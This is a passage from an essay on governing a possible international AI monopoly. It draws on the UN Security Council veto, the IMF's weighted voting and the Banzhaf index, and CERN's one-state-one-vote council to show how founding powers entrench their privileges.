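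Expectations can also change after the leader has signed. A leader that expected fifteen years of dominance would choose to bind itself. If a breakthrough in AI then persuaded it that it could dominate for another forty years, it would do better by leaving the agreement. In the model, the bound leader gets 60 a year for ever, which is true only if the agreement holds, and Schweller disputes that it would. The result also depends on weaker states keeping their side of the bargain after the leader has declined, although by then they might demand better terms.

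Several other factors that the model omits favour binding. The risk of sabotage by rivals would reduce the value of trying to dominate. Economic growth would make the lean years after dominance more important. If every payoff grew by 4 percent a year, the threshold would rise from about 21 years to about 91. The model also counts only the country's own payoff, but a government might accept limits because it cared about other countries, or because it feared what its domestic opponents would do with unlimited power after the next election.

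The model treats the length of dominance as fixed, but the leader's choice could affect it in ways that favour domination. A leader that chose to dominate could use its AI to find and stop potential challengers, whereas sharing its technology might help them catch up. The leader could then have strong reasons to refuse a bargain that would have suited a victor in 1945.

### What the leader would still need from others

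The postwar bargain also depended on the United States needing its allies' help. The Americans wanted West German soldiers, European bases and governments that would resist Soviet pressure, and they could not get these through threats alone. An AI leader that had automated most work and could defend itself with machines might need very little from anyone.

Ikenberry's claim that a wide gap in power encourages binding may not hold when the gap is extreme. In 1945 the gap was wide, but the Soviet Union had an enormous army and America's allies had something to offer. If a gap became so wide that weaker states could neither help nor harm the leader, they would have nothing to bargain with. None of Ikenberry's cases comes close to that, so they can't show how a leader with a decisive lead would behave.

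Postwar settlements are more relevant to a leader that is months ahead and expects rivals to catch up. In December 2026 the United States was roughly in that position. Its companies still relied on foreign chip suppliers, so it had reasons to accept limits in return for lasting cooperation. Its partners also had some power to punish a broken promise, but they would lose that power if the US lead became decisive.

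The project's partners would have to ask for more than a signed treaty. After its first twenty years, the North Atlantic Treaty lets any member leave on one year's notice, and the other members cannot prevent it. MacAskill tries to get around Schweller's objection with kill switches and divided encryption keys, which would give other states some physical control over the project. After the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026, the partners would also have good reason to insist that Congress approve the agreement and that no president could withdraw from it unilaterally.

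## Permanent seats and vetoes: the UN Security Council

The strongest states in the alliance that won the Second World War gave themselves permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Each can block the Council's decisions and cannot lose that power without its own consent. The founders of an AI monopoly might want similar protection, and the Council's eighty-year record is the best evidence of how it would benefit them and harm everyone else.

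### How the great powers set the terms

The United Nations was first the name of a wartime alliance. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China signed the Declaration by United Nations on 1 January 1942, committing themselves to defeating the Axis powers, and 22 other governments signed the next day. In October 1943 the same four called for a permanent organisation based on the "sovereign equality" of peace-loving states. According to *Research note on the UN Charter* (van der Merwe and Hadshar, Forethought), an American draft already contained a small council with a great-power veto by the end of that year.

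From August to October 1944 the four powers negotiated a joint draft at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. They agreed on most of the structure but not on how the Council would vote. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, argues that the leaders of all four powers wanted a veto. They disagreed about whether a permanent member should have to abstain when the Council considered a dispute involving that member.

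The Soviet Union rejected any duty to abstain from votes on its own disputes. It expected to have few friends on the Council, and the League of Nations had expelled it for invading Finland. The United States could accept such a duty more easily because it expected to win most votes. Yet in January 1945 even Roosevelt worried that the Council might take up a quarrel between the United States and Mexico in which the United States had no vote.

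At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on a compromise. A permanent member would abstain when the Council was trying to peacefully settle a dispute it was party to, but it could still veto sanctions or military action. Each great power could therefore be sure the Council would never order force against it. The veto also won over the US Senate, which had kept the United States out of the League of Nations. Truman later wrote that no arrangement without a veto would have passed the Senate, which approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

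Van der Merwe and Hadshar think some kind of veto was close to inevitable. James stresses that much else could have turned out differently, including the number of vetoes and who held them. The two views are compatible, since James accepts that the UN could not have existed without vetoes for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. China got its seat because the United States wanted a counterweight in Asia, and France got its seat largely because Britain wanted another European power beside it.

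### What the smaller states obtained at San Francisco

Delegates from about fifty countries met in San Francisco on 25 April 1945 to complete the Charter. Many objected that the veto contradicted the promise of sovereign equality. Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, proposed requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion. He could accept a veto over military action, because the great powers would do most of the fighting, but he opposed "a veto on a talking match".

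France might have led the opposition but accepted a permanent seat instead. The remaining critics had little leverage. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, ripped up a copy of the draft in front of them to show what defeating the veto would mean. He also said the United States could make an alliance with Britain and the Soviet Union "and be done with it". This was go-it-alone power in Gruber's sense, since the smaller states would have found such an alliance worse than an unequal UN.

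On 20 June the responsible committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. More than a third of the participating delegations did not vote for it, yet the conference signed the Charter six days later.

The smaller states won some concessions. On 1 June the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, insisted that the veto cover even the discussion of a dispute. The United States objected, and Stalin gave way after an American envoy raised the matter with him in Moscow. The General Assembly, where every member has one vote, gained a broad right to debate anything within the Charter's scope. A state outside the Council gained the right to take part in decisions about using its troops. The conference recorded separately that a member might withdraw if an amendment changed its obligations without its consent.

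The critics also won a promise that members would reconsider the Charter. Under Article 109, if no review conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to hold one would go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members could then call the conference, so no permanent member could veto it.

The Assembly kept to the timetable, deciding in 1955 to hold a conference "at an appropriate time" and setting up a committee to recommend a date. The Soviet Union voted against the plan in the Security Council but could not stop it. The committee never agreed on a date, and no review conference has met. Even if one had, its proposals would have needed ratification by all five permanent members. The smaller states had won a guaranteed debate about the terms without any power to change them. A similar promise in an AI treaty would be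 worth more if the founders' privileges expired when the talks failed, because the founders would then have a reason to reach agreement.

The UN took the narrow-coalition route, and other states then gave the result their general consent. The Charter came into force only after all five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it, so any one of the five could have blocked the UN's creation alone, but no other state could. Most of today's 193 members joined later, on terms they had no part in writing.

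### How the Council votes

The Council has fifteen members. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Each member has one vote. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine votes for a procedural decision, and nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" for any other decision.

Read literally, this would require all five permanent members to vote yes. In practice, a permanent member can abstain or stay away without blocking a decision. In the summer of 1950, the Council passed resolutions supporting South Korea against the North Korean invasion while the Soviet Union was boycotting it for failing to seat China's Communist government. In 1971, the International Court of Justice described the practice as generally accepted.

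If Y is the number of votes in favour and V is the number of permanent members voting against, a non-procedural decision passes when

Y ≥ 9 and V = 0.

Some invented votes show what follows.

| Votes cast | Result |
|---|---|
| 14 in favour, one permanent member against | Fails |
| 8 in favour, 7 abstaining | Fails |
| 9 in favour, 6 elected members against | Passes |
| 9 elected members in favour, 1 against, all five permanent members abstaining | Passes |

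Seven elected members can also defeat a proposal by withholding their votes, because that leaves only eight of the nine votes it needs. But they have to act together, while a permanent member can block a proposal alone. On 17 September 2026, a draft resolution to extend UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran received 11 votes in favour and two against, with two abstentions (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). It failed because the votes against came from Russia and China, which are both permanent members.

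The great powers announced at San Francisco that they could also veto the decision on whether a question is procedural, although James reports that no such vote has arisen since 1959. The duty to abstain that they accepted at Yalta has been weaker in practice than on paper because nobody can enforce it. Chesterman (2025), in *Untied Nations?*, notes that permanent members have voted on, and even vetoed, resolutions about the peaceful settlement of disputes despite the Charter's reasonably clear text.

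### Why the five must agree to any change

Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly's members and ratification by two-thirds of all UN members (129 of 193), including all five permanent members. Even if 192 states ratified an amendment, it would fail if the one holdout were a permanent member. A permanent member can block an amendment simply by never ratifying it, whereas abstaining on a Council resolution doesn't veto the resolution.

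The great powers had a good reason to demand a veto over Charter amendments. Without it, two-thirds of the members could have abolished the Security Council veto, and a state that relied on that veto for its safety would have foreseen this before joining. The rule that reassured the great powers in 1945 also lets each of them block any later reduction in its power.

Members have enlarged the Council only once. It originally had six elected members and needed seven of its eleven votes to make a decision. By 1963 decolonisation had raised the UN's membership from 51 to more than 110, and the new states wanted more seats. On 17 December that year the General Assembly voted to add four elected members and raise the threshold to nine. Of the permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, while the United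 States and Britain abstained. Yet all five later ratified the change, which took effect on 31 August 1965.

Founders may therefore accept a reform they first opposed, especially if they lose little by it. The permanent members kept their seats and vetoes, but when all five agreed, they now needed votes from four of the ten elected members instead of two of the six, a modest loss of control. Refusing the reform would have offended dozens of new states whose support both superpowers wanted.

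The Council has also changed without amendments to the Charter. In 1971 the General Assembly voted to recognise the government in Beijing as China's representative, and that government took over the permanent seat from Taiwan. Russia inherited the Soviet seat two decades later. The Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members. Reinterpretation has changed who holds a permanent seat, but it has never added one or removed a veto.

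### Reform in 2026

Governments broadly agree that the Council's membership is out of date. Africa and Latin America have no permanent seat, and Asia has only China's. In July 2026 the General Assembly again postponed the reform negotiations to its next session. China welcomed the decision and called for consensus (Xinhua, 2026, *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform*). In September the Assembly's outgoing president, Annalena Baerbock, said that members had put forward different options for the first time, but she considered agreement by all five permanent members "not really realistic" (Louis, 2026, *UNGA President sees some progress towards UNSC reform*).

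Countries outside the five permanent members also obstruct reform. Uniting for Consensus, a group led by Italy that includes Pakistan, has used procedural manoeuvres to prevent UN members from adopting a negotiating text. India complained in October that the demand for consensus had become a "disguised, de facto veto" and that 17 cycles of talks had produced nothing (IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026)).

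Many states that want permanent seats also want the veto, even though they criticise it. India argues that new permanent members without a veto would be "second-class" (Press Trust of India, *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be "second-class"*, 2026). The African Union opposes the veto in principle but demands it for new African seats as long as it exists. The United States has endorsed permanent seats for Japan, Germany and India, yet Chesterman finds that it has never supported a formal proposal to create them.

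France and Britain have kept the same formal powers since 1945, while India, still under British rule when the Charter was signed, has become a nuclear power and one of the world's largest economies without gaining a permanent seat. That shift took decades, but the ranking of AI powers could change within a few years. If the treaty founding an AI monopoly named permanent members, it could soon give a veto to a country with little AI capability while denying one to a country that could build a rival project.

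### Whether the veto has been worth its price

The main argument for the veto is that it kept the great powers in the UN. None of the five permanent members has left, whereas the United States never joined the League of Nations and several other great powers left it. But the League may seem to disprove the argument, because it had even more vetoes than the UN, since most of its decisions needed unanimity.

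The details of the departures give more support to the view that a veto keeps powerful states in. In 1931 Japan blocked a League Council resolution on its invasion of Manchuria, but it walked out in 1933 after the League's Assembly condemned it under a procedure that did not count the votes of the parties to a dispute. The Soviet boycott of 1950 also supports this view, because Moscow returned in August after seeing what the Council could do in its absence. Germany, however, left the League in 1933 because it meant to rearm, and a stronger veto would probably not have kept it in. The five powers may also have stayed in the UN because membership was little burden to them and the Council could do nothing serious to them.

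The veto has kept the Council from acting whenever a permanent member or one of its allies is involved. According to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), permanent members had cast 320 vetoes by 7 April 2026, blocking 265 proposals.

| Permanent member | On admitting new members | On peace and security | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 51 | 105 | 156 |
| United States | 7 | 87 | 94 |
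| Britain | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| China | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| France | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 60 | 260 | 320 |

Russia and China each cast at least one more veto in September, on Iran. Veto totals measure the harm poorly because governments often drop a proposal when they expect a veto, and because the Soviet Union repeatedly vetoed the same countries' membership applications in the UN's early years.

Promises of restraint have not lasted. In September 2022 the United States said it would use its veto only in "rare, extraordinary situations", and pointed out that since 2009 it had cast four vetoes to Russia's 26 and China's 12. By September 2025 it had cast at least six over the war in Gaza alone. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes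 one such debate, held on 1 October 2026 about the Iran vetoes. These debates make a permanent member explain its veto in public, but the Assembly can't override it.

Defenders of the veto reply that an inactive Council may be better than one that great powers can turn against each other. RAPSI's *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон* (2026) reports that Anna Evstigneeva, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, said in October that the veto was a guarantee against new global threats. Russia has an obvious interest in that view, but the argument is serious because a majority that voted for military action against a nuclear power could start the war it wanted to prevent. The argument is much less persuasive when a veto blocks a ceasefire or a panel of sanctions experts. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Human Rights Council in 2024 that the Security Council's failures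 over Gaza and Ukraine had "severely — perhaps fatally — undermined its authority".

### Why governments still want the Council's approval

Despite these complaints, governments still ask the Council to approve their military operations and compete for its elected seats. In *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (2005), the political scientist Erik Voeten argued that the Council's value comes from working as a pact among powerful states, rather than from fair procedures, representative membership or consistent use of law. When these states let an operation go ahead, other governments and their publics can infer that it is unlikely to threaten the great powers' basic interests or provoke a wider conflict, while a lack of approval gives them a shared signal to be suspicious. On this account, the veto makes approval informative because a great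 power that felt threatened could have blocked it.

Council approval may reveal less agreement than Voeten supposes. In March 2011 the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya by ten votes to none, with Russia and China among the five abstainers. NATO's air campaign then helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and both countries complained that it had exceeded its mandate. Voeten's defenders could answer that Russia and China punished the breach by vetoing a resolution on Syria that October. Even so, governments that had relied on the March vote as a sign of great-power agreement were mistaken.

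Ian Hurd, also a political scientist, puts more weight on belief. In *After Anarchy* (2007), he argues that the Council has authority when states believe they ought to respect its decisions, regardless of reward or punishment. He suggests that the long debates at San Francisco helped smaller states accept unequal terms, even though they changed little in the text. Such beliefs can also restrain powerful states. In 1992 the Council imposed sanctions on Libya over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya argued that the United States and Britain were misusing the Council, and offered to let a neutral court try the suspects. In 1998 African governments announced that they would stop observing some of the sanctions. The United States and Britain then accepted a trial before Scottish judges in the Netherlands, which Hurd reads as an attempt to protect the Council's standing.

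But self-interest could explain the same events. African governments gained little from isolating Libya, and the American and British governments wanted a trial before the sanctions collapsed. Researchers can observe whether a state complies much more easily than whether it believes it should.

Hurd's account would matter most to an AI monopoly that needed other governments to carry out its decisions. The Security Council needs this help because UN members never gave it the standing forces the Charter envisaged. A state that stops believing in the Council's authority can therefore weaken a sanction by ignoring it. A monopoly that inspected foreign data centres would need similar cooperation, but one that could enforce its rules with its own AI could go much longer without other governments believing in its authority.

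## Votes weighted by money: the IMF

The IMF lends to countries running short of foreign currency. Its founding treaty, unlike the UN Charter, does not give named states a veto. A member's votes depend mainly on how much money it commits, so power can in principle shift as economies grow or shrink. This might appeal to the founders of an AI monopoly, who could not know which countries would matter most ten years later. Yet the United States has always been able to block the IMF's largest decisions on its own, even though its share of the votes has roughly halved since the 1940s.

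### How members get their votes

Each member commits a sum called its quota, which the IMF measures in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own unit of account. An SDR was worth about $1.34 in August 2026. A member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus a number of *basic votes* that is the same for everyone. Basic votes make up 5.502 percent of the total, which gives each of the 191 members about 1,452. If Q is a member's quota in SDRs, it has

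1,452 + Q/100,000 votes.

*IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026) puts Ethiopia's quota at SDR 300.7 million. This gives Ethiopia 3,007 quota votes on top of its 1,452 basic votes, for a total of 4,459, or 0.09 percent of all votes. The IMF lists the American quota at SDR 82,994.2 million, which brings the United States to about 831,394 votes, or 16.49 percent. Basic votes make up about a third of Ethiopia's total and less than 0.2 percent of America's.

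As a concession to the equality of states, the founders gave each member 250 basic votes, which together made up about 11 percent of all votes at the start. Quotas then grew many times over while the number stayed at 250, and by the 2000s basic votes had shrunk to about 2 percent of the total. Small states lost this power without anyone voting to take it from them, because the founders had fixed the number of basic votes but let the quota-based votes that favored rich states grow. In 2008 members agreed to triple basic votes and to fix them as a percentage of all votes, so that later quota increases could not erode their share again.

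A formula guides the size of quotas without settling it. According to the IMF, GDP has a weight of 50 percent, openness 30 percent, economic variability 15 percent and currency reserves 5 percent. Openness covers a country's payments to and receipts from the rest of the world, and variability covers how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate. If G, O, F and R are a member's shares of the world totals for these four measures, its calculated quota share is proportional to

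(0.50G + 0.30O + 0.15F + 0.05R)^0.95.

The exponent slightly favours small economies. It raises a score of 0.1 percent by about 41 percent and a score of 20 percent by about 8 percent. The IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100, and members bargain over how closely to follow them.

The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) lists most members' quota shares, and Yaregal gives the American share. The voting shares below follow from the rule for basic votes.

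| Member | Share of quotas (%) | Share of votes (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 17.42 | 16.49 |
| Japan | 6.47 | 6.14 |
| China | 6.40 | 6.08 |
| Germany | 5.59 | 5.31 |
| India | 2.75 | 2.63 |

Japan still has more votes than China, whose economy is more than four times as large. India has more than a sixth of the world's people and about a fortieth of the votes.

### How 15 percent becomes a veto

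Most IMF decisions, including decisions on loans, need only a majority of the votes cast. Setting the interest rate on those loans or suspending a member's voting rights takes 70 percent of all votes. Changing quotas, creating new SDRs or expelling a member takes 85 percent. An amendment to the IMF's founding treaty generally needs 85 percent of the votes and the support of three-fifths of the members.

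Suppose a decision needs T percent of the votes and one member holds v percent. The others can reach the threshold without that member only if 100 − v is at least T. The member can therefore block the decision alone when

v > 100 − T.

At the 85 percent threshold, any member with more than 15 percent of the votes can block a decision alone. Without the United States, the other members together have 83.51 percent, 1.49 points too few. Japan has the next-largest share, which is less than half of what it would need to block alone. At the 70 percent threshold, blocking takes more than 30 percent, so the United States must find partners. Japan and Germany would bring it to 27.94 percent, and adding France would take it past 30.

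Other groups could block the largest decisions if their members voted together. The European Union's members have about a quarter of the votes. The ten countries that belonged to BRICS in 2025, which include China, India, Brazil and Russia, have just under 17 percent, but China and India often disagree.

The executive board, which handles daily business, usually decides by consensus and rarely holds a formal vote. The voting weights still matter, because every director knows who would win a vote. Most of the 25 directors represent several countries. Ethiopia shares a director with 16 other African countries, and the whole group has 1.40 percent of the votes.

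### A veto that outlasted its votes

The IMF's first quotas were political. Raymond Mikesell, an economist at the US Treasury, recalled in a 1994 memoir that his superior, Harry Dexter White, asked him for a formula that would produce a ranking White had already chosen. The United States was to come first, Britain with its colonies second at about half the American figure, the Soviet Union just behind Britain, and China fourth. Mikesell looked for economic statistics that would give roughly this result.

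The United States began with about a third of the votes. The largest decisions needed 80 percent, so it could block them as long as its share stayed above 20 percent. By the 1970s its share was heading below that level. Members then amended the treaty, effective 1978, to raise the main threshold to 85 percent, which let the United States keep its veto with fewer votes. Lowering the threshold would itself take 85 percent, so members cannot do it without American consent.

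Weights have therefore changed more than the American veto has, but they have changed slowly. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double total quotas and give large emerging economies a bigger share. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explained that key parts needed acceptance by 113 members with 85 percent of the votes, so they could not pass without the United States, which then held 16.75 percent. President Obama's administration had backed the package, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015. It took effect in January 2016 and raised China's voting share from under 4 percent to about 6. According to the IMF, it also put Brazil, China, India and Russia among the ten largest members. The American share fell by only a fraction of a point, so the five-year delay had spared the United States only a very small loss of voting power.

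The next reform, which the governors approved in December 2023, avoided changing any member's share by raising every quota by 50 percent. Shalal reported for Reuters that it won nearly 93 percent of the votes and largely followed an American-backed plan. Members had also agreed to give the sub-Saharan countries a third seat on the executive board, as TRENDS MENA's *IMF agrees on rise in funding, extra Africa board seat* reported. This gave Africa another director but no additional votes.

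Even this increase stalled. It cannot take effect until members with 85 percent of quotas consent in writing. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent had consented, but the United States had not. Without the United States, the total cannot exceed 82.58 percent. The IMF repeatedly extended its original deadline of November 2024, and in May 2026 its board moved it to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). In April 2026, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, had said she was optimistic about getting approval from Congress that year, according to Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). In mid-October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to secure that approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core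 Missions* (2026).

This delay is hard to attribute to a wish to protect American power, because the Trump administration had asked Congress for the money and the increase leaves the American share and veto intact. Ranck and Smith note in *BWC Backgrounder* that a cut in another American credit line to the IMF would offset the larger quota, and they point to a disagreement between the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury over how to count the cost. The delay has also done little harm, because the IMF can keep operating on borrowed money. An AI monopoly that needed new rules before training a dangerous model might have no such stopgap, and a founding member's budget dispute could then hold up everyone.

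### What would happen if votes followed the formula

Members had planned to have possible approaches to changing quota shares ready by June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project (2025), an organisation critical of the IMF, reported that they had postponed this work until spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles. The resulting *Diriyah Guiding Principles* (IMF, 2026) state that quota shares should better reflect members' places in the world economy while "avoiding excessive change" in any single review. Members have also agreed to work on a new formula.

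Boston University's *A Challenging Imperative* presents a report by Maia Colodenco, Florencia Asef Horno and Marina Zucker-Marques, who simulated what would happen if every IMF quota strictly followed the existing formula. The American voting share would fall from 16.49 to 13.99 percent, and China's would rise from 6.08 to 13.84 percent.

The United States would lose its sole veto, since everyone else would have 86.01 percent of the votes. It could still block a decision with one partner holding slightly more than 1 percent, and it would probably find one easily. China would also need a partner, with slightly more than 1.16 percent.

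Members could try to preserve the American veto by raising the threshold again, as they did in the 1970s, but a threshold of 87 percent would also give China a veto. Only a threshold above 86.01 percent and no higher than 86.16 percent would keep the American veto without creating a Chinese one. A small change in the world economy could then undo the arrangement. A veto that depends on being much larger than everyone else is hard to defend once a rival has almost caught up, and the leading AI powers may be closely matched when they negotiate.

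The simulation also shows that while China would gain votes, Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and several other regions would lose them. Raising basic votes would help most developing countries but reduce China's share. Colodenco and her colleagues recommend combining more basic votes with either a new formula or a special increase for China. They consider strict use of the present formula politically unrealistic, and Boston University calls the loss of the American veto "a non-starter" in current negotiations.

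### Voting share and voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In the 1960s the board of Nassau County, New York, gave its six members 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a decision needed 58 of the 115. Any two of the three largest members could pass a measure, and no group without two of them could. The member with 21 votes, 18 percent of the total, could therefore never affect a result. The lawyer John Banzhaf used this case in 1965 to argue that weighted voting did not work as its designers claimed.

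The measure named after him counts how often a member's vote turns a losing group into a winning one. List every possible group of members that has enough votes to win. A member is critical to a group if the group would lose without it. If member i is critical sᵢ times, its *Banzhaf index* is

βᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

Take three members, A with 50 votes, B with 49 and C with 1. The following groups can win.

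| Votes needed | Winning group | Critical members |
|---:|---|---|
| 51 | A and B | A, B |
| 51 | A and C | A, C |
| 51 | A, B and C | A |
| 85 | A and B | A, B |
| 85 | A, B and C | A, B |

When a decision needs 51 votes, A is critical three times and B and C once each. Their indices are 60, 20 and 20 percent, so B has no more power than C despite having 49 times as many votes. When a decision needs 85 votes, A and B are critical twice each and C never is, so the indices become 50, 50 and zero, although each still has the same number of votes.

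The economist Dennis Leech applied the index to the IMF in 2002. He found that the United States had considerably more power over ordinary decisions than its 17 percent share of the votes, because its share was so much larger than any other member's. The higher thresholds for important decisions reduced that advantage. The United States could block those decisions but had little ability to get one passed, since many combinations of other members could block them too.

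The index treats every possible group as equally likely, although governments have friends and enemies. It also mixes the power to pass a decision with the power to stop one. This difference matters for an AI monopoly, because the power to stop a training run would protect a member well against reckless development but poorly against the monopoly never sharing anything.

### Why some institutions adjust faster

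In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues that votes in an institution are more likely to keep up with changes in the world when dissatisfied members have somewhere else to go. If members could easily create or use a competing institution, those in charge have to offer them better terms or risk losing them, but they can refuse when competition is hard.

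He argues that an institution is hard to compete with when it becomes more useful as more states join and when creating a rival takes great resources. Emergency lending has both features, because a rescue fund needs enormous reserves and works best when one lender can bring all the creditors together and set conditions. Development lending has neither to the same degree, because many governments and banks can pay for a road or a dam.

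This makes the IMF and the World Bank a useful comparison. The same conference designed both in 1944, and they have nearly the same members and similar weighted voting, but the World Bank lends for development. Lipscy finds that voting shares in the World Bank have followed members' economic weight more closely than those in the IMF. Japan became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in the mid-1980s but did not reach joint second place in the IMF until the early 1990s.

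China gave the theory a harder test in 2013, when it proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) while the IMF reform was stuck in Congress. The United States urged its allies to stay out. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and Germany, France and Italy followed. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members. China gave itself the same kind of veto that the United States has in the IMF, since it has about 26 percent of the votes and the largest decisions need 75 percent.

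Lipscy's theory correctly predicts that China would build its rival institution in development lending, where entry is easier, even though China's main complaint at the time was about the IMF. Attempts to compete with the IMF have achieved less. Japan proposed an Asian monetary fund in 1997 but dropped the idea after American opposition. East Asian governments later built a $240 billion pool of emergency credit, but a member can draw only 40 percent of its allowance without an IMF programme, and none has ever drawn on the pool.

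The evidence that the AIIB forced older institutions to adjust is weaker. The IMF agreed the terms of its reform in 2010, well before China proposed the bank. Congress approved the reform in the same month that the AIIB's treaty took effect, after supporters had warned that further delay would encourage such rivals. In 2018 the World Bank's members agreed to raise China's share of the votes from about 4.7 to about 6 percent, while its share in the IMF stayed where it had been since 2016. That fits the theory, although the increase only brought China's World Bank share to about the level of its IMF share. The Asian Development Bank, the AIIB's closest competitor, has left China with between 5 and 6 percent of the votes, less than half of Japan's share.

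China has also become an emergency lender. Sebastian Horn and colleagues estimated in 2023 that it had provided $240 billion in rescue lending to 22 countries by the end of 2021. This has yet to win it more votes in the IMF. Having an alternative to the IMF seems to give a country some bargaining power, but not enough to overcome a member that can veto a change in voting shares.

### When members have nowhere else to go

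An AI monopoly would remove most of the pressure that Lipscy describes. As with Gruber's go-it-alone power, the worse off a member would be outside, the less the founders need to offer it, even if it has become much more important since joining.

No country has left the IMF since the 1960s, despite decades of complaints about how it allocates votes. Even the United States stayed while it withdrew from dozens of other bodies. Countries that might need a rescue would lose a lender they could not easily replace if they left. The IMF has therefore been durable even though the dispute over who should run it remains unsettled.

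A legal monopoly would leave some members with a partial alternative. A country that had stopped training frontier models but kept its chips and engineers could credibly threaten to start again. Only the few countries able to build frontier AI would have this leverage, and using it would mean threatening to restart the race that the monopoly was meant to prevent. Under a factual monopoly with a decisive lead, even those countries would lose this leverage.

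Members can also bargain by offering something the institution needs. In 2009, during the financial crisis, China agreed to lend the IMF up to $50 billion, and emerging economies pressed for more votes as they supplied money. An AI monopoly would need money, chips and electricity at first, so contributors could ask for votes in return. If it later earned its own income and built its own chips, latecomers would have little to offer, and votes based on the original contributions could last indefinitely.

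The founders could make the voting weights adjust automatically, so that changes wouldn't depend on later bargaining. Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's project, did this after 1973. Each member's investment share, which determined its votes, was tied to its use of the satellites. The American share fell from about 61 percent at the founding to roughly a quarter by the mid-1980s, without a new treaty negotiation for each change. But the United States accepted that rule while European governments were developing their own satellites and rockets, so its partners already had some prospect of an alternative.

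An AI monopoly would also have trouble deciding how to weight its members' votes. IMF members' economies keep growing outside the Fund, so anyone can see that China has outgrown its quota. If the monopoly's members stopped building their own frontier AI, nobody could observe which of them would have become better at it. The founders would need to agree on another measure, such as money, computing hardware or population, while the strongest member still needed the others to sign.

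## One state, one vote, with budgets scaled to income: CERN

At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, each of the 25 member states has one vote in the governing council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. Germany's contribution for 2026 is about 121 times Estonia's. Founders of an AI monopoly who couldn't agree on how to weight votes might want to copy this, since nobody would have to measure which country mattered most. But in the 1990s CERN's members added a second count, weighted by financial contribution, which lets two large contributors hold up a budget that the other 23 members support.

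### Twelve founders

After the Second World War, the most powerful particle accelerators cost more than any one European country was willing to spend. In December 1949 the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed, in a message to a conference in Lausanne, a laboratory that many European states would fund together. Governments met in Paris in December 1951 and set up a provisional council the following February. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) opened for signature on 1 July 1953 and took effect on 29 September 1954.

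CERN's founders were Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany and Yugoslavia. Several had been at war with one another less than a decade earlier, and Yugoslavia was communist. CERN took the narrow-coalition route, but its founders weren't trying to hold anyone back.

Equal voting seems to have caused little argument. *High Modernity in Geneva*, a scholarly chapter on CERN's history, describes early quarrels over budgets, contracts and the scientists' independence. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* describes the effort to keep military and industrial interests out. Neither records a dispute over equal voting, though this is weak evidence because neither is a full history of the negotiations.

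CERN's choice of subject probably made equal votes easier for governments to accept. According to Shells and Pebbles, the founders avoided research on nuclear energy because its military and industrial uses made it too sensitive for governments to share. Particle physics needed enormous machines but had little or no direct military use, so an outvoted government stood to lose only some money and a say over which machine to build. When six European governments founded Euratom in 1958 to develop nuclear energy, they gave the larger members more votes.

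Budget shares did count in bringing CERN's Convention into force. Seven states had to ratify it, including Switzerland as the host, and together they had to be due to pay at least 75 percent of the budget. Britain and France each had a share of almost 24 percent, so the Convention could have taken effect if one of them stayed out, but not if both did.

### What the Convention gives each member

Each member sends up to two delegates to the Council but has a single vote. The number of votes needed depends on the decision.

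| Decision | Votes needed in the Council |
|---|---|
| Ordinary business | A majority of states voting |
| The annual budget | Two-thirds of states voting |
| A new programme, the scale of contributions or the choice of director-general | Two-thirds of all members |
| Admitting a new member | All members |
| Amending the Convention | Written acceptance by all members |

Contributions depend on net national income, which is what a country's residents earn in a year minus the wear on its buildings and machines. If Yᵢ is a member's average over the three latest years with statistics, its basic share of the budget is

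Yᵢ / (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ).

The Council can depart from this formula if two-thirds of all members agree. It can reduce a member's bill in special circumstances, such as a low income per person, and it can cap the percentage any member pays towards a programme. Any state in the programme can block a later change to the cap by voting against it, so a large payer can keep its cap even though it has only one vote.

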